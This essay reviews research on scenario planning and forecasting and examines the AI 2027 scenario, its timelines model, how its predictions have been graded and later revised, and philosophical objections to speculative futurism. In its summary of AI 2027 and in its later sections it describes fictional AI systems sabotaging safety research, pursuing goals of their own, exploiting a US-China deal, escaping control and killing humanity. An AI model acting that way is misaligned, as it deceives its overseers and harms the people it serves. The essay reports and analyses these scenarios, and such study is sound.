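Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 100% doesn't fix the problem. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. The expert then thinks of four ways it could break up and gives each 15%, but keeps the chance of staying together at 80%. The total is now 140%, and scaling it to 100% leaves a 57% chance of staying together and a 43% chance of breaking up. The expert has learned nothing new about Canada but now thinks a break-up is more than twice as likely as before. Tetlock's foxes also adjusted their figures to add up to 100%, and their accuracy still fell to the level of the hedgehogs, who had been less accurate before.

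This experiment did measure accuracy, but on very few questions. Tetlock tried the exercise on the future of Canada and of Japan's economy, and Econlib reports that it led experts to give higher probabilities to events that didn't happen. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by little more than one percentage point. If it had voted the other way and Canada had broken up, the higher probabilities experts gave to a breakup would have looked more accurate.

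### Training that improved accuracy

Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, a similar amount in probability, or no training. The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 2012.

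Mellers and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible one. In the first year, scenario training improved accuracy and probability training improved it more. For people working alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments.

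The exercises were different, so this result does not necessarily contradict Tetlock's. The scenario training taught people to consider more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so it addressed the mistake the Canada experts had made. Tetlock co-authored both tournament studies.

The improvements may not carry over to forecasts about a society transformed by AI. Questions in the tournament stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers as news came in.

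### Tests of scenario planning itself

Scenario planners often hope to make managers less sure of their predictions. Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1993 with MBA students, who estimated ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. Schoemaker thought the conjunction fallacy was responsible. On this theory, writing a story about an outcome makes it seem more probable, so people widen their range to include it, which helps to correct their overconfidence. But Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident than a control group in their fifty-year forecasts of quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago.

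*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested how scenario planning affects the judgement of people who make such decisions for a living. The researchers ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies choosing freight investments for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon comparing all of them. They filled in the same questionnaire before the workshop, after the morning session and at the end.

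At an ocean port, the experts changed about 70% of their judgements on 15 possible investments, either reversing a recommendation or becoming more or less sure of it. But their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% before the workshop to 81.4% at the end of the day.

More worryingly, the morning session moved experts' recommendations for the real port towards what would work in their assigned scenario. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's scenario gave no information about which future was coming. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Some of this shift may come from a wish to be consistent, because the groups had just voted on which investments were useful. Still, the result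 gives anyone who has read only one detailed scenario about AI a reason to be careful about planning around it.

At the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. Commitments to specific projects fell from 65% of choices before the workshop to 50% after it. Like the college governors who rented classrooms, the experts became more willing to keep their options open. But there was no control group, and the questionnaire indicated which strategies were more flexible, so the workshop may not have caused the whole change. Nobody knows yet whether the flexible choices were better, because the 30 years aren't over.

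Advocates also say that scenario planning helps organisations react faster to change. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran projects lasting about four months at four companies. They asked 42 participants at the start and end to rate their organisation's agility from 0 to 6. The average ratings changed by only about a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. The study was slightly smaller than planned and had no comparison group. Participants also completed the second questionnaire at the end of the last workshop, before their companies had time to use what they had learned. The result counts against a large, immediate change in how people see their company, but it is little evidence of how the company would cope with another oil shock.

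Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, complain that researchers have tested few of the 23 distinct methods of creating scenarios. In their view, no experiment on scenario planning has both chosen participants at random from the people it was meant to represent and randomly assigned them to a scenario group or a control group. This is hard to do with real managers, because a company can't easily have half its executives plan with scenarios and keep them from talking to the other half.

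Researchers therefore tend to run these experiments on students. In 2013 Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one or a control group. They found that using scenarios made the students less influenced by how a choice was worded and happier with their decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that this result would hold for managers facing a real strategic problem.

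They also tried and failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment, and they count the findings of Phadnis and colleagues as further evidence against his explanation. Those findings are weaker evidence because Phadnis and colleagues asked how sure people were of a recommendation, while Schoemaker asked for a range of values. A planner could become less certain about future freight traffic but remain just as certain that the port needs a new rail line.

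### Stories and talks about AI

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about AI and jobs, randomly dividing them into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news item from Menon's university, reports that the dates didn't meaningfully change when people expected jobs to disappear or whether they supported responses such as retraining and a universal basic income. It describes people as slightly more anxious when the date was nearer, but also reports that only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than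 an imminent date. With three dates to compare, the 2060 result could also be chance.

Menon and Zhang assigned the dates at random, so their study is good evidence that a date in a short text has little effect. It is weaker evidence about detailed scenarios, which give readers events to picture and reasons to expect them.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to that. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 attendees gave before and after. The attendees estimated the probability that AI would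 cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one band, because people chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The average rose from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of the attendees didn't change their answer. People who knew less about the subject tended to change their answers more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

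There was no control group, and some attendees may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to Soares. The attendees had also chosen to go to a talk with an alarming title. Their initial median was 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who answered a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded.

Attendees also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But Kuhn and Sniezek's students also became more confident about murder rates fifty years away after reading scenarios. The newcomers at Harvard may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have found extinction easier to imagine. An experiment could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to read the arguments as a list and others to read them as a story. But it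 couldn't show whether either group's estimates had become more accurate, because there is no date by which anyone could score them.

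## AI 2027: a detailed scenario checked against events

Some predictions in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) have already come due, unlike the Harvard audience's estimates. The scenario starts in mid-2025 and describes the arrival of superhuman AI, with dates and figures that readers can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, who leads a RAND forecasting leaderboard, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that they weren't recommending anything.

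The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, do well in demonstrations but often fail in use. By early 2026, AI makes research on AI software go 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI can do nearly all of the company's programming, and China steals a copy. AI systems then take over the research, each generation building a better one, and within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

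In one ending, the race continues. AI systems with goals of their own come to run almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and narrowly keeps its AI under control.

### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, then threw the complete draft away and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and AI performance, about 25 war games, and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says they tried for a while to write a happier ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. Their failure is weaker evidence than it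 might be, because they already agreed that AI would move very fast.

The AI 2027 team didn't expect every detail to come true. For example, they had to give the AI some particular goal, and chose one that Lifland recalls thinking was 10% or 20% likely. Rating the whole scenario as more likely than that one detail would be the conjunction fallacy. Lifland also says that a writer who picks the most likely outcome for every month will describe a future that is too calm, and he thinks the team probably erred in that direction. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

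The title misled some readers. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 75% likely that AGI will come later. Alexander explained at the launch, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project and that other team members had later medians. The team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as one in which AI advances faster than in about 80% of possible futures.

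### The growth curve and its critics

To show why 2027 was plausible, the team published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that the leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model uses estimates of AI systems' time horizons from METR, a research group that tests AI. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In early 2025 the best systems could do 15-minute programming tasks 80% of the time. The model's central estimate was that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

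The date then depends on whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones. A task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, is 13 doublings away from 15 minutes. If every doubling takes 4.5 months (exponential growth), AI gets there in 58 months, in early 2030. The team also used a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹²) ≈ 34 months

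That is early 2028. If the doublings continue forever, they take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The model's own dates are earlier because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research. The team gave each of the two curves a 45% probability and left 10% for slower growth.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* goes through it point by point. One objection is that the present time horizon doesn't appear in the formula 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), so an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would also reach an infinite time horizon by 2029. The team replies that a weaker AI would be further back on the curve, where doublings take longer. This is a fair answer, but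 it means the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The team offers two arguments for that shape. First, an AI that beat people at programming tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. The curve must therefore steepen at some point if such an AI arrives, but not necessarily before 2027. Second, planning and noticing mistakes help with all long projects, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new skill than going from one minute to two. How much less is a matter of intuition, and Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. Applied from the start, those rates would make the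 time horizon infinite in 64 months and 15 months, respectively.

titotal also objected that the model fitted the past badly and left out important uncertainty. It treated the starting time horizon and the 10% reduction as exact, although many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different dates. The team agreed about the many curves. Run backwards, the model also implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been without AI.

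This was largely a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 in 2025 and would multiply it by 8.5 once it was a superhuman coder. Halfway between, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing this made the model's median date nine months later. The full set of corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. But the team kept the steep curve, and Lifland later raised its weight to 90%.

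The model's median moved by more than two years when its authors corrected it, so it can support the claim that superhuman coders might arrive by 2027 but gives little evidence about which year is most likely. titotal drew a stronger conclusion, that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this. Lifland replies that anyone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and that ignoring the question amounts to assuming AGI is far away. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a response by a third party, praises the technical critique but argues that titotal is too confident about the philosophy. Someone considering law school needs only a rough idea of whether the chance is nearer 1% or 30%, not an exact date, and the corrected model is at least an argument against 1%.

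A separate defence is that the story never depended on this model. Lifland told AXRP that the team used their forecasts of computing power directly in the scenario, while the timelines model mainly explained reasoning they had already done. They made few changes to the story's dates because rewriting it would have been so much work. If so, a bug in the model doesn't refute the story, but the model doesn't independently support it either. The date comes from Kokotajlo's view in 2024 that AI mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks, and that much more training on such tasks might be enough to supply it.

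### Scoring the first chapter

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is 0.5 if progress that takes six months in the scenario took twelve months in reality. They averaged the multipliers within each category, such as computing power, and then across the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they summarised it as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%.

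Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the start. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* chose a lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and its authors didn't want that category to dominate. Still, the choice of average affects the result as much as the extra months of data did.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
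| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The scenario's grade on time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matches the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph on the scenario's website. That graph didn't come from the model and had a bug of its own.

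The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the speedup had grown about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point than the team had assumed. AI Futures Project adds that the team made its original estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Nobody can observe the speedup directly, so both the prediction and the outcome are estimates.

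Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace. AI agents struggled to win widespread use, as the story predicted. Some of the correct predictions were easy, and they admit that one passage, on the written rules that companies give their AI, was already true when they published it. The story was wrong about competition. In it, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most. They were assessing their own work, but *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put events only about a month behind the story.

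At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event 21 months into the story would happen after about 32 months (21 / 0.65). The rise from automated programming to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, events moved more slowly than in AI 2027 but slightly faster than Kokotajlo expected when it was published. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. If that means the middle of the year, 39 months after publication, he expected events to run at 59% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median was 2030, which implies about 37% on the same assumption.

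### The forecasts turn round

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The April 2025 medians below are for the superhuman coder. The other medians are for a less demanding milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
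| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to new METR measurements, which suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In the Second Thoughts discussion, the forecasters reported that company revenue had pulled further ahead of their prediction and that valuations were about on trend.

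In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the overall pace at 70–90% of the story's and tried a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts with how much faster AI makes a company's programmers and assumes that the gain, meaning the multiple minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present multiple of 2, a doubling time of five months and a multiple of 20 for an automated coder:

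5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. But the present multiple is uncertain. Staff at the AI company Anthropic had put it at 4 on average, and a METR study had found as little as 1.04, which METR thought was too low. With a multiple of 4 the formula gives September 2027, and with 1.04 it gives spring 2030. Lifland's own forecast had an even wider range, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

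On 10 November 2026 the team moved much further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Their figure matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74).

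All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors are calling for such a slowdown, and if it happens, the forecasts can't be scored.

They support the new dates with several extrapolations. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the AI researcher. Extending the share of research work that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their larger model that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but they rely heavily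 on data about one company, so they confirm one another less than results from independent methods would.

METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2-fold. In the story, AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, so events would probably be behind the story instead of ahead of it.

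The size of the speed-up surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given it a probability below 4%. Either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues concentrate on faults in the model but reach no firm conclusion. Nine months before this result, AI's effect on research speed had been the scenario's worst-scoring prediction. Research may really have accelerated that sharply, but the change from last place to five months ahead also shows how uncertain the measurements are.

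### From capability to society

One reader in the Second Thoughts discussion objects that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it then suddenly takes over most office work. Correct predictions from the first story do little to support the second, because people who expect slow change make much the same near-term predictions, as both camps found at their July 2025 workshop. Lifland still expects useful evidence before AI can do nearly everything people can, though he thinks interpreting it will require care.

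The speed of AI research is a better test of the scenario than the early chapters' other predictions, because an explosive rise in AI's abilities should begin with faster research. If later measurements confirm the 1.7-fold speed-up, that will favour the scenario, even though its writers also thought that speed-up unlikely, because people who expected slow change had less reason to predict it. It won't settle whether the acceleration continues. Skeptics argue that even clever researchers need computing power to run experiments. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster, a modest gain that would have to compound for the scenario to happen.

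Even if the story were right about AI research, most of its claims about society would remain untested. The numerical results that Lifland and Kokotajlo discuss cover test scores, time horizons, computing power, company finances and research speed, but not jobs, politics or war. The main political events come in 2027 or later: the Chinese theft, the committee's vote, and a 2028 deal between the United States and China that AI systems use for their own ends.

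The economic claims also depend on assumptions that no programming test can check. Alexander points out that during the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked for it. In the scenario, superintelligence reorganises industry in about one year, and Alexander admits to being skeptical. He also calls the scenario vague about social change after superintelligence. The reader who saw two stories also doubts its politics. In the hopeful ending, people accept losing their jobs because they receive welfare, but the reader expects voters to demand that the government shut the AI companies down.

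Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", offers a little evidence about his skill at predicting society. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted AI that reasons in writing before it answers, the benefits of giving AI more computing power while it works on a problem, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. These successes count for more than the 2025 grades because they were much less obvious when he wrote. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that he got many things wrong, though they give no tally. For example, AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. His successes include a political prediction, the export controls, but the essay stops at 2026, before the period when AI transforms society in *AI 2027*.

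The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, will be harder to score on politics. Before its release, Lifland told AXRP that it was at least partly prescriptive, with the American government acting as the authors hope it would. If the real government acts differently, that won't be a forecasting error. Readers can still check its assumptions about the technology, including AGI by about 2030 if nobody slows it down.

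## Objections to speculative futurism and the replies

Some critics of scenarios like *AI 2027* object to the whole practice of imagining a technology, working out its effects and then telling people what to do about them now. They call this speculative futurism, and it concerns them much more than the dates or the growth curve. Their argument developed in a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic scale. In the early 2000s, manufacturers were getting new particles from nanotechnology for circuits, textiles and cosmetics, while some ethicists were debating immortality and mind-reading machines.

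### The disappearing "if"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that speculative arguments go wrong when they treat a possibility as a reason to act now, however unlikely it is. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He accepts, for example, that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But somebody then shortens this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research can soon stop ageing is complicit in murder. That would give everyone a duty to support the research now, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

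One objection to speculative futurism is that it treats the chance of an effect if its cause occurs as the overall chance of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 5% chance of arriving within 30 years, and a 90% chance of causing mass unemployment if it does. The chance that it arrives and causes mass unemployment is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, but someone who overlooks the condition would prepare as if it were 90%.

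One of Nordmann's examples of how people drop the "if" is a trend line. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces recorded that paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" could mean adding the same number of bits in each period or multiplying by the same factor. If the first increase took four years, adding 38 bits every four years gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while multiplying by 20 every four years gives more than a million bits. Natural speech falls between the two, so the predicted date depends on which kind of growth the reader assumes.

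The forecast was too early, but less foolish than Nordmann made it sound. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with roughly 160 in conversation. These devices decode attempts to speak, which fits Nordmann's point that nobody was on the way to reading thoughts.

Nordmann takes his AI example from a passage Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006. Bostrom argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider that such machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann objects that this reverses the burden of proof, as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. He reads Bostrom as moving from "we can't rule it out" to "it is as likely as not".

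Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility. That was reasonable, since twenty years later forecasters disagree about whether such AI is a year or decades away. Nordmann makes a stronger point when he asks for evidence about the "if". He points to global warming, where the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and only then looked for ways to slow it. The equivalent for AI is to study what systems can do and how fast they are improving, and researchers can do far more of this now than in 2007.

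### Which futures deserve attention

Nordmann's other main complaint is that ethical concern is limited, and that people who direct it at incredible futures neglect what is already happening. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008, and King, Whitaker and Jones set out her argument and answer it in *Speculative Ethics* (2011). Roache argues that some speculative possibilities would do great harm or great good, and that ethicists should work out which are which so that people can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. If ethicists refuse, in her view, science develops without moral guidance, and they can only deal with problems that have already arrived or are about to.

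King and colleagues answer that there are infinitely many possibilities and the argument doesn't pick out any of them. Roache had compared the choice to a search for a child trapped in a cave, where rescuers go in even if they will probably fail. In their version, more children are trapped in other caves and there are too few rescuers to search every cave, so the team should go first where its chances are best.

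The cave example works because each cave holds one child. If one cave held a thousand children, a 1% chance of saving all of them would save ten lives on average, while a 90% chance of saving a single child would save less than one. People who worry about extinction think their case is like the cave with a thousand children. But then anyone can win the argument by imagining more lives at stake, so the 1% itself needs support. King and colleagues point out that a new chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, and nobody would ban chemistry because of that.

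King and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that speculative problems may deserve attention, but that people should weigh them by likelihood and by the size of the harm or benefit, with some preference for present problems. In one of their cases, Francis Collins, who led the American genome programme, predicted in 1999 that doctors in 2010 would choose preventive drugs from a patient's genetic tests. By 2010 this had not happened on the scale he described. Yet the Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues credit this foresight with helping to produce useful guidelines and legislation.

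The other case is "grey goo". In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the world. The image dominated public ideas about nanotechnology, and Drexler later complained that the fear was interfering with research. The grey goo debate was useful only if somebody could and would build the machines. The genome money, by contrast, had gone to questions that needed answers regardless of when personalised medicine arrived, such as whether employers and insurers may use genetic information.

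The philosopher Armin Grunwald offers a different reply to Nordmann. He accepts speculation about new technology if people examine what each claim about the future rests on, but he calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. An essay on life without paid employment, for example, can help people see what they value in their jobs even if nobody knows how likely that life is, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to tax AI companies this year. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, also defends imagining futures, provided that a wide range of people examine together how plausible and desirable those futures are.

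### The extinction literature under review

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's objection to AI. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for work on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit from the 233 results, which left 81 to analyse. For each paper, they asked which assumptions made the future it described sound plausible.

Bareis and colleagues found that many authors begin with AI and soon move on to AGI or superintelligence without clearly defining either. A considerable share bring in consciousness, self-awareness or sentience, often as something that more computing will eventually produce. One author expects AI to form motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Others give figures for events that have never happened, such as a 5% chance of AGI within a few years. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures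 make their authors look like experts and imply that somebody must act. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, infrastructure and political conditions that the AI they fear would depend on.

The point about consciousness is less serious, because an AI could do great damage through hacking and persuasion without being aware of anything. Some of the 81 papers define dangerous AI by these abilities. The omission of chips and money matters more, because a machine that needs enormous data centres also needs people to build and power them.

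But the sample excludes blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the debate. They also searched before the publication of *AI 2027*, which discusses chips and geopolitics at length. They conclude that the proclaimed futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise. The review doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Academics could write weak papers about AI extinction whether or not the danger was real, so finding such papers should barely change our estimate of the danger.

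### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Bareis and colleagues share Nordmann's worry about attention, and so do some editors. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry about attention is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic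 risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, and others about benefits.

Participants who read catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more. This is evidence against the objection that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since the participants only read some headlines. It is weaker still about institutions, because a regulator with ten investigators has to decide where to send them, even though a person can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding,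 expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to track budgets and staff time.

One version of the objection is that talk of extinction creates hype, which draws investment into AI and attention away from its harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. If so, hype and fear would rise together even if neither caused the other, which makes the cause hard to establish.

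Professions do sometimes neglect important questions. King and colleagues describe how bioethicists concentrated on the moral status of embryos in stem cell research and gave too little attention to informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. But scientists were already destroying embryos at the time, so bioethicists were neglecting some present problems in favor of another, and a ban on speculation would not have helped.

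### Stories as data

Another objection is that futurists treat stories as data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, raised it himself in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. Someone who cites *The Terminator* in an argument about AI isn't reporting an observation. Its machines attack people because the plot required an enemy, and counting hostile robots in films would mainly measure what audiences like to watch.

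Fiction can also mislead people who assume it must be false. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. He got the details wrong, since his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a real one. If Roosevelt had first met the idea in Wells, he might have dismissed the letter as science fiction.

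Wells had been reading the chemist Frederick Soddy on radioactivity, and the evidence that atomic bombs might be possible came from that research, not from Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. This suggests a reply to the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on fiction, since their book includes a story, several chapters long, about an AI that escapes control. A reader can set the story aside and see which reasons remain. Without its plot, *AI 2027* still offers data on computing power and AI performance, a disputed growth curve and some guesses about politics. Those reasons may still be too weak, but readers have to judge them without the plot.

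### "AI is different"

In *But AI is Different*, the blogger AgentMa (2026) objects to another habit, answering skeptics by saying that AI is different. When a skeptic observes that people have controlled other people by force for millennia, and so can probably control AI, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable than any slave and have stranger goals. If the skeptic says that a shortage of computing power will hold AI back, the reply is that a clever enough AI will find a way around it.

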